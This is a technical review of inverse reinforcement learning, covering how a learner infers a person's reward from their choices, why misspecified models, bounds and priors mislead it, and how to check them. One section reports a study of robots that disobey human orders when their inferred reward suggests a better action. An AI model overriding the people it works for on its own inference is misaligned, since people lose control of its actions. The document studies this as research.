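Hong and colleagues first tested their theory on three small grids. The simulated person could head for a distant goal worth 3 or stop at a nearer square worth 1, with lava to avoid and a 30% chance of moving in an unintended direction. The learner had to infer only the goal's value, within a range of 1 to 4. Some simulated people underestimated the chance of slipping, and others had too low a discount factor. In both cases, small divergences led to small errors in the inferred value.

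The second task was Lunar Lander, a game in which the player steers a spacecraft onto a landing pad. The unknown parameter was the pad's horizontal position. The simulated players either misjudged the effect of their thrusters or hadn't finished learning the game. The error in the inferred position again grew no faster than the divergence.

For the human test, ten people played a version of the game with simplified controls. They tended to misjudge gravity and crash before moving far enough sideways. The researchers trained a policy to imitate the players' pooled recordings and treated it as the true human policy. They then gave the learner a series of models that mixed this policy with a near-optimal one. As the share of the human policy rose, both the divergence and the error in the pad's position fell.

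These results are encouraging, but the tests were fairly easy. Each had only one unknown number within a known range, which left no room for shaping. On the grids, the range also prevented the learner from inferring that the goal was worth less than the nearer square. In the human test, the models improved by moving straight towards the right answer, which was itself a model of ten people's pooled behaviour. Skalse and Abate cite a 2021 study by Lawrence Chan, Andrew Critch and Anca Dragan that tested a wider range of biases from psychology. The study found that wrong models could cause large errors in the inferred reward, and that these shrank as the models improved.

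A more realistic model of a person doesn't always reduce the error in the inferred reward. Suppose A is worth 2 more than B, and the person has β = 1.2 but also a slight bias against A that lowers its log odds by 0.4. The log odds of picking A are then 1.2 × 2 − 0.4 = 2. A learner that assumes β = 1 and no bias infers the correct difference of 2, but only because its two errors happen to cancel. If a researcher corrects β to 1.2 but overlooks the bias, the learner infers 1.67. The theorem still holds, because the correction increased the divergence. But the researcher couldn't have detected that increase, because the theorem's divergence is calculated at the true reward, which they don't know.

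### Options the person didn't have

A learner can also be wrong about which options the person had. Rachel Freedman, Rohin Shah and Anca Dragan showed in 2020 that this kind of error is sometimes catastrophic, according to Skalse and Abate. Suppose a canteen lists soup, stew and fish, but the fish always sells out before a certain customer arrives. The customer picks soup and stew equally often. A learner that assumes all three were available and that β = 1 infers that fish is infinitely worse than the other two. With a reward bound of 1, it infers rewards of 1 for soup, 1 for stew and −1 for fish. The bound keeps the estimate finite, but fish could still be the customer's favourite.

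The opposite mistake is less serious. Suppose the fish is sometimes available, but the learner doesn't know this and sees only the days when the customer takes soup or stew. It still infers the right difference in reward between those two, because under the Boltzmann formula the ratio between the probabilities of two options doesn't depend on what else is on offer. A designer who isn't sure whether an option was available can therefore leave it out of the model, though the learner will then learn nothing about that option.

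## Inferring rationality and beliefs along with the reward

A learner that doesn't know how a person's wants lead to choices can put a prior on the choice rule as well as the reward, and infer both from behaviour. Suppose someone picks A over B 90% of the time, and the learner has enough data to know this exactly. Its prior for Δ, the advantage of A, is uniform from −2 to 2, and its prior for β is uniform from 0 to 10. The choices determine only the product βΔ, which is 2.2, so Δ lies between 0.22 and 2, with a posterior median of 0.66. If the prior for β were uniform from 0 to 100 instead, the median would be 0.21. The learner's estimate of how strongly the person prefers A therefore depends on how reliable it expected them to be.

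A negative β describes someone who tends to pick the worse option. If β can range from −10 to 10, the learner assigns a 50% probability to the person preferring B, and further choices between A and B will not change that.

### Every reward fits some planner

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, study the general problem by describing a person as a pair (p, r). Here r is a reward function with values between −1 and 1, and p is a planner, a rule that turns any reward function into a policy. The planner contains all the person's skill, biases and mistakes. The learner already knows the environment and the person's policy, which is what they would do in every state, and only has to split that policy into p and r.

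Any reward function fits the behaviour perfectly when paired with a planner that outputs the observed policy whatever reward it receives. More data can't narrow down the reward, because the learner already has the whole policy.

Take a commuter who catches the 8:05 four days a week but stops for coffee on Fridays and misses it. Most people would guess that he wants to be on time and underestimates the Friday queue. Other pairs fit equally well:

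- He is a perfect maximiser who gets a reward of 1 for whatever he does and 0 for anything else, so he wants to miss the train on Fridays.
- He has no preferences, and his planner ignores rewards.
- He always takes the action with the lowest reward, and whatever he does has a reward of −1, so everything he does is a mistake.
- He has the planner and reward that most people would guess, but with both signs reversed. He wants to be late, and he fails four days out of five.

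A reward bound can't exclude the last pair, because −r lies between −1 and 1 whenever r does. The bound does limit the harm, but not by much. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a 2017 theorem by Tom Everitt and colleagues, which shows that whatever policy a machine follows, its regret is at least half the largest possible under some reward within the bound. Suppose r is the reward under which the best and worst policies differ most in value. A policy in the lower half of that range has at least half the maximum regret under r, and a policy in the upper half has at least half the maximum regret under −r. In a single choice between A and B, the largest regret is 2. A machine can limit its expected regret to 1 by tossing a coin, and no other rule guarantees less. Restricting rewards to between 0 and 1 wouldn't help with this choice either, because 1 − r also reverses every preference.

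### Why simplicity does not settle it

Armstrong and Mindermann ask whether a prior that favours short programs, like the one discussed earlier, could help the learner identify the true pair. A short program can produce the policy from any pair that fits, by applying p to r. Another short program can build each of the first three pairs in the list from the policy. Each of those three is therefore at most c bits longer than the simplest pair that fits, where c is a small number that depends on the programming language. Reversing both signs also takes a short program, so the fourth pair is within c bits of the true one.

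The argument assumes a language in which these operations are short, and Armstrong and Mindermann include this in their definition of a reasonable language. Someone could design a language that gives the true pair a one-character name, but they would already have to know the pair.

However, a pair that is at most c bits longer can be much less probable. If c is 100 and the prior halves with every bit, the true pair could start with 2¹⁰⁰ times the weight of the degenerate ones. Armstrong and Mindermann's argument therefore also depends on their conjecture that the true pair is much more complex than the degenerate ones. They argue that a true account has to specify the strength of every bias, including why irrelevant numbers affect what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. It also depends on judgements that the policy does not settle. For example, Americans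 and Indians explain the same behaviour differently, and people disagree about which answers to a well-known betting puzzle are rational.

The conjecture could be false, because the shortest way to describe everything a person would do may be to describe what they want and how they plan. The true pair would then be about as short as the policy. But length still wouldn't distinguish it from the pair with reversed signs, because a program that picks the lowest number is as long as one that picks the highest, and changing the signs in a list of rewards doesn't make the list longer.

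Other measures of complexity don't help much. If running time counts as well as length, the planner that ignores rewards is still as simple as the policy. Penalising only complex rewards favours the zero reward, and penalising only complex planners favours the perfect maximiser. Requiring the planner and the reward to be about equally complex would exclude the first three pairs, but Armstrong and Mindermann point out that a learner could divide the states into two groups and use a different degenerate pair for each.

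### Assumptions that observation cannot supply

Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that a learner needs assumptions about what people want, or how well they pursue it, that don't come from observing their behaviour. They call these "normative assumptions". People must share some of them, since they often agree about each other's aims and mistakes.

Even weak assumptions of this kind can be useful. In the opening example, knowing that β is positive is enough to show that the person prefers A. A single known preference can establish the sign of β. If more money is better for the person and they usually take £10 over £5, β is positive in that choice. The learner must then assume that β has the same sign when the person chooses between A and B.

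Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, tested this approach on a larger scale. They simulated twelve kinds of demonstrator on grids that each had 196 squares, including seven with rewards. Six made no random errors: one was optimal, one short-sighted, one overconfident and one underconfident, and two gave too much weight to immediate rewards. The other six were noisy versions of these.

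The learner modelled the demonstrator's planning with a neural network structured like a planning algorithm. One method trained the network on the demonstrator's behaviour in 7,000 tasks with known rewards, then used it to infer the rewards in 1,000 others. Another method used no known rewards. It first trained the network to imitate an optimal planner, then adjusted the network and the inferred rewards together. The scores below are the true reward earned by planning perfectly with the inferred rewards, as a percentage of the maximum.

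| Learner's planner | Demonstrators without noise | Noisy demonstrators |
|---|---|---|
| Network that learned from known rewards | 87% | 92% |
| Network that began near optimal, then adjusted | 87% | 86% |
| Network that assumed optimality | 87% | 47% |
| Network that assumed Boltzmann rationality | 75% | 85% |
| Exact calculation that assumed near-optimality | 96% | 48% |

When the demonstrators were not noisy, learning their biases was no better than assuming they were optimal. A machine only needed to find the best square to score well, and most of the biased demonstrators ended up there anyway. Learning helped most clearly with the two noisy demonstrators that overweighted immediate rewards. With known rewards, the learned planner scored more than 98% on both, compared with 77% and 75% for the network that assumed Boltzmann rationality.

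Shah and colleagues conclude that the harm from the network's inaccuracy outweighs the benefit of learning the biases. Their results support this for demonstrators without noise, where the exact calculation did best, but with noise the exact calculation did far worse than the learned planners. They also didn't test an exact calculation that allowed for noise, which might have done better than every method they compared.

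Another result closely matches Armstrong and Mindermann's argument. When the network adjusted the planner and the rewards together without starting near optimal, its score fell to 2.6% for all twelve demonstrators, as one would expect if the planner had learned to ignore the rewards. Yet this version predicted behaviour best. In new grids with the same rewards but different walls, it predicted 72% of the optimal demonstrator's actions, compared with 64% for the version that started near optimal.

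Learning from known rewards requires knowing what the person wanted in thousands of tasks. It also assumes that the person plans the same way in the remaining tasks, though Shah and colleagues acknowledge that people's biases may differ between tasks.

### When irrationality makes rewards easier to infer

A person's biases can help a learner that does know them. As in the earlier single choice, mistakes show how strong a preference is, which can't be seen from optimal behaviour. Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021) prove in *Human irrationality* that if the learner knows β and the exact choice rates, noisy behaviour in some single choices identifies the reward completely, while optimal behaviour reveals nothing about it.

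Systematic biases can help in the same way. In a driving simulation with four candidate reward functions, a driver who planned seven steps ahead merged between two other cars under all of them, so the learner learned almost nothing. A driver who planned only three steps ahead left the road to overtake if speed mattered enough to them, and watching this driver removed about half the learner's uncertainty. Chan and colleagues also compared types of irrationality on small random tasks. At their best settings, all but one were more informative than full rationality, though many other settings were less informative.

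The advantage disappears if the learner has the wrong model. When it treated biased people as Boltzmann-rational, it could do worse than if it had ignored their behaviour and kept its prior. For example, a short-sighted person may head for a small reward nearby because they don't see a larger one further away, and the learner concludes that the small reward is nearly as good as the larger one. In many cases, assuming the right type of bias with the wrong strength still worked better than assuming Boltzmann rationality. The people were simulated, so the experiments don't show how easily a learner could identify a real person's type of bias.

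### False beliefs and odd preferences

A planner also includes the person's beliefs. In another of Armstrong and Mindermann's examples, a poker player has a hand that only one unlikely hand could beat, and she calls an opponent who is betting very confidently. She may be calling because she wants the money and trusts the odds, or because she wants to flatter her opponent by letting him win and trusts his confidence. She is acting rationally in both cases, but the two reward functions are exact opposites.

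The commuter with the two routes is a numerical example of the same problem. With γ = 0.9 and β = 1, the direct train is worth 8 and the interchange route 8.1, given that the onward trains are late 10% of the time. Suppose the commuter is Boltzmann-rational but takes the direct train on 85% of mornings. They may believe that the onward trains are late 30% of the time, or they may know the true rate and dislike changing trains by 1.8. Either would reduce the value of the interchange route to 6.3.

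If the operator published its punctuality record and was believed, a commuter with the false belief would switch to taking the interchange route 52% of the time, while one who disliked changing trains would carry on as before. Without such a test, a reward bound can determine which explanation the learner accepts, perhaps wrongly. If the learner assumes that nobody dislikes changing trains by more than 1, it must conclude that the commuter thinks at least 19% of the onward trains are late. A machine might then overrule a commuter whose beliefs were correct.

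The earlier formula for compatible rewards gives a reward that fits the behaviour for any discount factor γ and any transition probabilities the learner assumes, so choices alone can't rule out any value of γ or any set of beliefs about transitions. With 10 states and 3 actions, a policy supplies 20 independent numbers, but the unknowns are 30 rewards, 270 beliefs about transitions and γ.

Rawat and Rust say economists usually deal with this by assuming rational expectations, meaning that people's beliefs match the true probabilities. The analyst can then estimate the beliefs from records of what happened. If γ is also known, an anchor action is enough to recover the rewards. Rawat and Rust add that Abbring and Daljord showed in 2020 how to recover γ as well, given rational expectations and certain restrictions on the rewards.

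A simple restriction of this kind is that two options have the same immediate cost. Suppose a worker can accept or refuse each of two jobs that take the same effort today, and one pays 10 next week while the other pays 5. If β = 1 and she accepts the better-paid job 73% of the time and the other 5% of the time, the log odds of accepting differ by 4, so γ must be 0.8. But a perfectly patient worker who thought there was only an 80% chance of being paid would make the same choices, so we can't distinguish impatience from doubt about being paid unless we assume rational expectations.

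### When the reward is known

Sometimes the reward is obvious and only the beliefs have to be inferred. Rawat and Rust describe a 2025 study of professional tennis by Anderson and colleagues, who assume that a server gets a reward of 1 for winning the game and 0 otherwise. The direction of a serve then matters only because it affects the server's chance of winning, so servers' choices of direction reveal their beliefs about that effect.

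Suppose a server with β = 10 serves wide 60% of the time and down the middle 40% on a deciding point. Dividing the log odds, 0.4, by β gives 0.04, so she believes serving wide raises her chance of winning by 4 percentage points. If the records show that it lowers her chance by 2 points, she is making a mistake. We can't tell from her choices whether she puts her chances at 60% and 56% or at 50% and 46%, so Anderson and colleagues also need to restrict the form that beliefs can take. Someone who doubted the assumed reward could instead explain the same choices by saying that her beliefs are correct and she values serving wide itself at 0.06 of a win.

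### Treating means as ends

A learner can also infer the wrong reward by ignoring what people expect to happen next. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) gives the example of someone who chooses vegetables over ice cream. If she likes the taste, an assistant should cook vegetables more often, but if she chose them for her health, it should look for healthier ice cream.

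A common method infers rewards from comparisons between short stretches of behaviour, assuming that people count only the rewards within each stretch. Marklund and colleagues show that if people also count the rewards they expect afterwards, and each stretch is a single step, the inferred reward for a state is its whole future value plus a constant.

In a numerical version of the main example, a person waits for a place on a course, which comes up with probability 0.1 at each step. The course has a reward of −1 and leads to a prize with a reward of 20, after which the person goes back to waiting. Their average reward is 1.58 per step. The inferred rewards are 0 for waiting, 15.8 for the course and 18.4 for the prize. A machine that maximised these would keep the person on the course forever, because leaving it for the prize means a long wait afterwards. The person would then get a true reward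 of −1 at every step, the worst possible average.

### People who change their minds

All these examples use the same γ at every step. Many experiments suggest that people instead discount hyperbolically, so that a reward t steps away has a weight of 1/(1 + kt). Skalse and Abate (2025), in *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Agents with Non-Exponential Discounting*, study what behaviour reveals about such people's rewards.

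In their main example, joining a gym gives a reward of −1, exercising one step later gives −16, and the benefit a step after that is 30. With k = 1, the plan has a value of −1 − 16/2 + 30/3 = 1 at the start, so it is better than staying at home. But once the person has joined, exercising has a value of −16 + 30/2 = −1, so going home is better. A "resolute" person sticks to the plan, a "naive" person joins and then goes home, and a "sophisticated" person foresees this and never joins. Only exponential discounting, with its constant γ, rules out such reversals, and under it all three behave alike.

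Skalse and Abate define a noisy version of each type. For naive and sophisticated people, they prove that behaviour determines the reward up to a modified form of potential shaping. This form has no simple formula and must be computed backwards from the end of the task. Their results cover only tasks that end within a limited number of steps, because the hyperbolic weights 1, 1/2, 1/3, … have no finite sum.

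A machine acting for someone who discounts hyperbolically might plan with a constant discount factor γ, so that its plans stay consistent over time. The reward inferred from the person's behaviour may be no use for planning this way. Skalse and Abate prove that in almost any such task, for every reward there is another that produces the same behaviour but has different optimal policies under a constant γ. The exception is when γ equals 1/(1 + k), the weight the person gives the next step, and even then such pairs of rewards exist in some tasks.

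In the gym example, suppose the rival rewards are 1 for joining, −1 for exercising and 0 for the later benefit. A naive person would value joining at 1 and exercising at −1 when making each decision, as they did under the original rewards, so even their noisy choices would be identical. With γ = 0.9, joining and exercising is worth 8.9 under the original rewards, so a machine using them would help the person to exercise. Under the rival rewards, joining and going home is worth 1 and joining and exercising is worth 0.1, so the machine would sign the person up and let them go home.

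In the earlier shaping examples, the misleading rewards were very large, so a bound could exclude them. Here the misleading rewards never exceed 1 in absolute value, while the true ones reach 30. A bound of 1 would exclude the true rewards and keep the misleading ones. A prior that favoured small rewards would also lead the learner to favour the misleading ones, however long it watched.

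## Checking a bound and a prior against behaviour

A learner can compare what its assumptions predict with what the person does, even though it can't compare its inferred reward with the true one. The checks below run from the least demanding, which needs almost no inference, to the most demanding, which needs a second environment. The running example is a record of 1,000 choices between A and B, in which the person chose A 900 times. The learner assumes that β = 1 and that no reward exceeds 0.5 in absolute value, so Δ, the advantage of A, lies between −1 and 1.

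### Does any reward fit?

Extreme choice rates can rule out a combination of β and R. Under the assumptions here, the probability of choosing A is at most 73%. Someone at that limit would pick A about 731 times in 1,000, with a standard deviation of 14, so the actual count of 900 is 12 standard deviations too high. The probability of a count at least that high is about 3 × 10⁻⁴⁰, so for practical purposes the compatible set is empty.

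A much shorter record, of 40 choices, would have been enough. A person at the limit picks A at least 90% of the time in 20% of 10-choice records, but in only 0.8% of 40-choice records.

An empty set shows that at least one assumption is false, but not which one. The record fits both Δ = 2.2 with β = 1 and Δ = 1 with β = 2.2. The person may also have a habit that neither Δ nor β describes, such as favouring the first option listed.

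A bound may be false even if some reward within it fits the behaviour. The two-state person whose rewards reached 9.69 in size chose evenly, as would someone with a reward of −0.69 for every action. A bound of 1 allows the second person's rewards, so nothing the first person does in that environment conflicts with it.

### Is the posterior piled against the bound?

With a uniform prior from −1 to 1, the learner starts with 1% of its probability between 0.98 and 1. After the 1,000 choices, it has 97% there. The posterior density is about 60 million times as high at 1 as at 0.9, which suggests that it would keep rising past 1 without the bound.

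Some crowding of the posterior near the bound is normal when the true value is close to it. If Δ were exactly 1 and the person picked A 731 times, 22% of the posterior would lie between 0.98 and 1. A posterior can also peak at the bound because the data provide little information. With a uniform prior from −10 to 10 and 100 unanimous choices, the density peaks at 10 but is only about 1.3 times as high there as at 6. So it matters how steeply the density rises towards the bound, as well as where it peaks.

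For a single choice, this check uses the same information as the first. It is more useful when a reward has many feature weights, because it shows which weights have reached their limits. But a weight can reach its limit because the learner has left out another feature, in which case widening the bound would only make the wrong weight larger.

### Does the answer move with the bound or the prior?

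The next step is to repeat the inference under different bounds. For the 900–100 record, with β = 1 and a uniform prior inside each bound, the results are:

| Largest allowed Δ | Posterior mean of Δ | Predicted probability of A |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 62% |
| 1 | 0.99 | 73% |
| 2 | 1.96 | 88% |
| 3 | 2.20 | 90% |
| 10 | 2.20 | 90% |

The designer's choice of bound determines the estimate, which rises with the bound until it reaches about 2. Raising the bound further doesn't change the estimate, because the data then determine it. A normal prior centred on zero has a similar effect. The most probable Δ is 1.24 if the prior's standard deviation is 0.1, 2.17 if it is 1, and 2.20 if it is 10.

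When an estimate moves, the learner should check whether the fit changes too. Raising the limit on Δ from 1 to 3 makes the record about 10³⁸ times more probable at the best value of Δ, so the tighter limit was wrong. In the two-state example, raising R from 1 to 10 admits rewards that make very different predictions for γ = 0, but none of them fits the observed behaviour better. The estimate moves in that case because behaviour doesn't determine it, and the fit gives no reason to prefer either bound.

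An inferred reward can stay the same when the bound changes and still be wrong. The learner that recorded only the number of rooms in each flat wrongly inferred that an extra room was worth −2 to the tenant, and it would have inferred the same value under any bound well above 2.

### Does the reward predict new choices?

Suppose the learner fits its reward to 800 of the choices and predicts the other 200, of which 180 are A. A common score is the average negative log probability the learner gave to the person's actual choices, so lower is better.

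| Learner | Predicted probability of A | Correct guesses | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coin toss | 50% | 50% | 0.69 |
| Δ at most 1 | 73% | 90% | 0.41 |
| Δ at most 3 | 90% | 90% | 0.33 |

The tight bound does not change the learner's guesses about which option the person will pick, because the learner always guesses A under either bound. However, its probabilities fit the data poorly. It predicts 146 choices of A out of 200, more than five standard deviations below the actual 180. The full record of choices is roughly 50 million times more probable under the wider bound.

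A score is hard to interpret without a benchmark. The best possible score here is 0.33, because the person picks B a tenth of the time. If the person were indifferent, it would be 0.69. In this example, the designer can find the benchmark by counting past choices. In a larger problem, the designer can train a model to imitate the person without inferring a reward, and see how much better it predicts than the inferred reward does.

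A learner can predict behaviour well and still have the wrong reward. The tenant's choices were perfectly predictable from rooms alone, and the network that predicted best in Shah and colleagues' tests recovered almost nothing of the reward. We can't use prediction to choose a repair for the 900–100 case either, because a learner with β = 2.2 and Δ at most 1 also scores 0.33.

### Do different environments give the same reward?

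The missing feature shows up when the tenant moves to a market where all the flats are equally quiet. There the learner would infer a value of 1 for an extra room instead of −2. With 1,000 choices in each market, the standard errors are about 0.10 and 0.07, so sampling error can't explain the gap. If the learner allowed values between −3 and 3, each market on its own would pass all the earlier checks.

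Behaviour would also reveal the two-state person's large rewards. When γ falls to 0, this person leaves state 1 with probability 0.9999, but with β = 1, no reward within a bound of 1 predicts a probability above 0.88.

The learner should look for a single reward that fits both records, rather than compare the two inferred rewards number by number, because potential shaping can make them differ even when nothing is wrong. If no such reward exists, a feature may be missing, the bound may be too tight, or the person may be more careful in one setting than in the other. Even if one exists, the environments may have been too similar to expose an error, as the commuter's two timetables were.

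### Testing a model on early instructions

*Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) studies a setting where a human orders a robot to take an action at each step, and the robot can obey or do something else. The robot infers the human's feature weights from the orders so far and takes the action that looks best. If its model is correct and it uses the posterior mean of the weights, it does at least as well on average as a robot that always obeys, because it can correct some of the human's mistakes.

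The researchers then gave the robot the wrong features. In the simulations, each step offered ten actions with randomly drawn features, and the true reward depended on ten features. A robot with superfluous features obeyed more often than one with the right model, and still eventually gained as much as possible from its independence. A robot with missing features obeyed too rarely and could do worse than if it had always obeyed. Milli and colleagues conclude that it is much safer to include too many features than too few. That advice suits their simulation, where features vary independently, but it would not have been enough in the tenant's old market, where size and noise always varied together.

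Their test for missing features uses the first few orders. For each order separately, the robot finds the weights that make that order most probable, then checks whether the ordered action is the best under those weights. Suppose that, as far as the robot knows, three flats differ only in having one, two or three rooms, and the client asks for the two-room flat. No weight on rooms makes that flat the best, since a positive weight favours three rooms and a negative one favours one room. So either the client has made a mistake or they care about something other than the number of rooms.

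This test needs a bound because a single order makes the maximum-likelihood weights infinite, as unanimous choices did earlier. Milli and colleagues prove that, with a large enough limit on the length of the weight vector, the robot follows the first order it receives if and only if some set of weights makes that order the best. The result fails for a robot that uses a prior, because the prior can override an order that the features could explain.

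In the simulations, the robot obeyed its first ten orders while it ran the test. If too few orders passed, it kept obeying. This robot did better than one that relied on its model when features were missing, and equally well when none were.

However, the test can detect only a fairly large omission. With one feature, only the actions with the highest and lowest values can be best, so at most two of the ten actions pass. But with nine randomly drawn features, each of the ten actions is best under some weights. A robot that lacked just one of the ten true features would therefore find nothing wrong. The test also doesn't protect against a wrong β. Milli and colleagues prove that a wrong β doesn't change what the maximum-likelihood robot does, but their proof assumes unbounded weights, and the test requires a bound.

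### Corrections that no candidate explains

Bobu and colleagues programmed a robot to check each piece of human input as it arrived. In their 2018 experiments, a robot arm carried a cup while a person pushed it to correct its path. The robot's model included some of the features that might matter, such as the cup's height above the table. A push meant to keep the cup away from the person's body could also lower it, and an ordinary learning algorithm would infer that the person wanted the cup lower.

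To avoid this, the robot calculates the smallest push u\* that would have changed the known features by the same amount. It compares this with the actual push u and estimates

β = k / (2(‖u‖² − ‖u\*‖²)),

where k is the number of dimensions of the push. For an arm with seven joints, suppose the smallest push has a squared size of 4. If the actual push has a squared size of 4.5, β is 7, and if it has a squared size of 18, β is 0.25. A low β suggests that the person was trying to change something else.

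The robot converts β into a probability w that the correction was about a feature it knows. It then updates its weights by w times the usual amount, so if w is close to 0 it barely learns from the correction. To calibrate the conversion, the researchers asked 12 people to correct particular features and recorded their pushes. The estimated β was significantly higher when the robot's model included the feature being corrected.

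Twelve people then did four tasks in the main study. In two tasks the arm carried the cup too high, and in the other two it held the cup at the wrong angle. The robot's model included the relevant feature in one task of each pair. Participants saw the path they were supposed to teach, and tried both the cautious learner and an ordinary one without knowing how either worked. When the relevant feature was missing, the cautious learner had significantly lower regret (p = 0.001). When it was present, there was no significant difference, although 12 people are too few to rule out a small one. Participants also reported less unintended learning with the cautious method, but didn't rate it significantly better at completing the task, which makes sense because the robot doesn't learn what the person wanted from a push it ignores.

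The later extension, by Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections*, applies the idea to complete demonstrations. The robot infers β and the feature weights together, with the weight vector fixed at length 1 to set the scale. If every set of weights gets a low β, the robot concludes that it doesn't understand the demonstration. Twelve people moved the arm from a shelf to a table in four situations:

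- When they avoided a laptop, which the robot's model included, 10 of the 12 demonstrations gave the correct weights a high β.
- When they kept the cup away from their own body, which the model left out, β was low for all weights.
- When they did the same from a different starting position, some of them also happened to avoid the laptop. The robot was then confident, and wrong.
- When they kept the cup close to the table, they lowered it gradually, but the robot's formula favoured lowering it at once. A single demonstration left the robot unsure although its model included the feature. All 12 together gave the right answer.

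Bobu and colleagues acknowledge that a low β can result from either missing features or a wrong model of human choice. They expect more varied data to make it harder for one wrong candidate to explain all of it.

A low β indicates that behaviour looks random to the robot, so checking for one would not reveal the tight bound in the running example. With Δ fixed at 1, the 900–100 record gives a β of 2.2, which suggests a more reliable person rather than a worse model. The tenant's choices in the old market would also look reliable.

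### Features that the person didn't demonstrate

A model can include the right features and still get their weights wrong because the person demonstrating the task didn't pay attention to all of them. For example, someone showing a robot how to carry coffee may concentrate on keeping the cup upright and pass a laptop at varying distances. Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026), in *Robots That Know What to Ask*, use this variation to find features whose importance the demonstrations leave unclear. They simulate robots that either take a feature into account or ignore it, and record how much the feature varies in each case. They then check which case the person's demonstrations resemble more, and use a language model to set aside features that are probably irrelevant to the task.

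The behaviour model gives each feature its own β, which multiplies that feature's weight. High variation in a feature across demonstrations could mean that its weight is zero because the person doesn't care about it, or that its β is zero because they weren't paying attention to it. The demonstrations fit both explanations equally well, so the robot names the feature and asks for more demonstrations that take it into account.

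*Asking Smarter Questions* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026), a follow-up by the same researchers, replaces the extra demonstrations with easier questions, in which the robot shows the person two paths and asks which one they prefer. Before asking, the robot rebuilds its prior. It keeps what it learned about the well-demonstrated features, gives the neglected ones a flat prior, and concentrates the weights of irrelevant ones near zero. It then picks the questions that should reduce its uncertainty most, which are mainly about the neglected features.

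The simulations covered 20 combinations of scene and neglected features. On average, the reward score was 13.0% higher than with a standard prior after five questions and 11.3% higher after ten. The largest gain was 30.8%, after four questions in one combination. When the robot wrongly classed a well-demonstrated feature as neglected, it discarded useful information and started from a worse estimate.

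In a study with 12 people, the new prior improved the reward inferred after ten questions, as did an explanation of what to focus on, and the two worked better together. However, the researchers told the robot which features had been neglected, so the study tested the questions but not the robot's ability to detect neglected features.

The simulations also show how a bound can interfere with learning. When one feature was neglected and the robot told people to consider only that feature, the reward score rose at first and then fell. The answers increased the feature's weight but gave no information about how to balance it against the others. Because the weight vector was limited to a length of 1, the other weights had to shrink as this one grew.

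### Rewards that pass every check together

All these methods compare predictions with behaviour, so none of them can distinguish between rewards that predict the same behaviour. This also limits what they can show about a prior. If we group such rewards into classes, as before, the probability of any record is

P(record) = Σ P(class) × P(record | class),

where the sum runs over the classes. Only the total prior probability of each class appears, and the way the prior divides it among the members makes no difference.

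In the earlier example, a person chooses evenly in both states at γ = 0.9, with R = 1 and β = 1, and the compatible rewards have values of v(1) − v(2) between −1.05 and 1.05. One designer might put 90% of the prior probability within this set on positive values, and another might put 90% on negative values. Both would get the same score on every held-out choice, however long the record. But if γ fell to 0, the first would expect the person to leave state 1 more often than not, and the second would expect the opposite.

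Watching the person at γ = 0 would split the class and so show which designer was closer. But it would leave smaller classes, such as rewards that differ only by a constant, and wouldn't test the prior's weights inside them. If the prior also covers every possible choice rule, Armstrong and Mindermann's result means that a single class contains every reward. Behaviour can therefore show that a bound is too tight or a prior's support too narrow, if the mistake changes the learner's predictions, but it can't show whether the prior has the right weights inside the compatible set.

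## Acting on a partly recovered reward

A machine often has to act while several reward functions still fit everything the person has done. Suppose someone never clears out an old drawer because the effort would reduce their reward by 2. A machine could clear it without effort from anyone. Under one candidate reward function, which the machine gives a probability of 99%, the papers inside are rubbish and an empty drawer adds 1 to the person's reward. Under the other, which it gives 1%, one of the papers matters and losing it reduces the person's reward by K.

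An optimal person leaves the drawer alone under both, so the probabilities stay at 99% and 1% however long the learner watches. The record doesn't limit K either. The expected gain if the machine clears the drawer is

0.99 × 1 − 0.01 × K,

which is negative once K exceeds 99. If the learner takes K to be as large as its reward bound allows, a bound of 50 leads the machine to clear the drawer and a bound of 200 leads it to leave the drawer alone.

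Noisy choice would help only partly. With β = 1, someone whose papers are rubbish would clear the drawer by mistake 27% of the time, and someone with an important paper almost never would, so a long record would show which candidate is right. But the chance that someone with an important paper makes a mistake is about e⁻⁵² if K is 50 and e⁻¹⁰² if K is 100, so no practical record would be long enough to distinguish those values of K.

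### Averaging over the posterior

The standard Bayesian rule is to choose the policy with the lowest expected regret. In their paper on reward centroids, Lazzati and Metelli prove that this is the same as planning with the average of the candidate reward functions, weighted by their probability. This holds because a policy's value is linear in the reward, and the best achievable value under each candidate doesn't depend on which policy is chosen.

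The rule does best on average over people drawn from the posterior, but it guarantees nothing for any individual. With K = 50, the machine clears the drawer, and one person in a hundred loses 50.

Because behaviour did not determine K, the decision depends on the bound and the prior. If K is again taken to be as large as the bound allows, doubling the bound from 50 to 100 reverses the decision. If the learner instead spreads K uniformly between zero and the bound, the average cost is half the bound, and the decision changes at a bound of 198. (If the prior on K has a heavy enough tail instead of a bound, the average doesn't exist.) The prior probability of the important paper matters just as much. At 2% the machine stops clearing the drawer when K exceeds 49, and at 0.1% when it exceeds 999.

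If the true reward lies outside the bound, the machine's forecast of its own performance is wrong too. Suppose the bound is 50 but the important papers are worth 500. The machine forecasts a gain of 0.49 per drawer but loses an average of 4.01. Watching the owners for longer wouldn't correct the forecast.

### Planning with the centroid

The centroid of a set is its average point when every point has equal weight. Lazzati and Metelli's method takes the centroid of a bounded part of the compatible set. As well as making all policies equally likely, their choice of set gives the centroid a simple formula. They limit the value of each state and the amount by which each action falls short of the best one, instead of limiting the rewards directly. After rescaling, the centroids are:

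| Behaviour model | Centroid reward |
|---|---|
| Optimal | 1 for the person's usual action in a state they visit, 0 for any other action there |
| Soft-optimal | log π(a \| s) |
| Boltzmann-rational | log(π(a \| s) / max π(a′ \| s)) |

The last two formulas assume that the person visits every state. Under the optimal model, each action in a state they never visit gets an estimate of 1 divided by the number of actions, which is 0.2 when there are five.

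Doubling the bounds doesn't change any of these formulas. The set is symmetric between each shaping function v and its opposite −v, so shaping averages out to zero. Under the noisy models, that leaves only the part of the reward that behaviour determines. Under the optimal model, the learner also averages over how bad each unused action might be, from zero up to the bound. Doubling the bound doubles that average for every unused action, which only changes the reward's scale.

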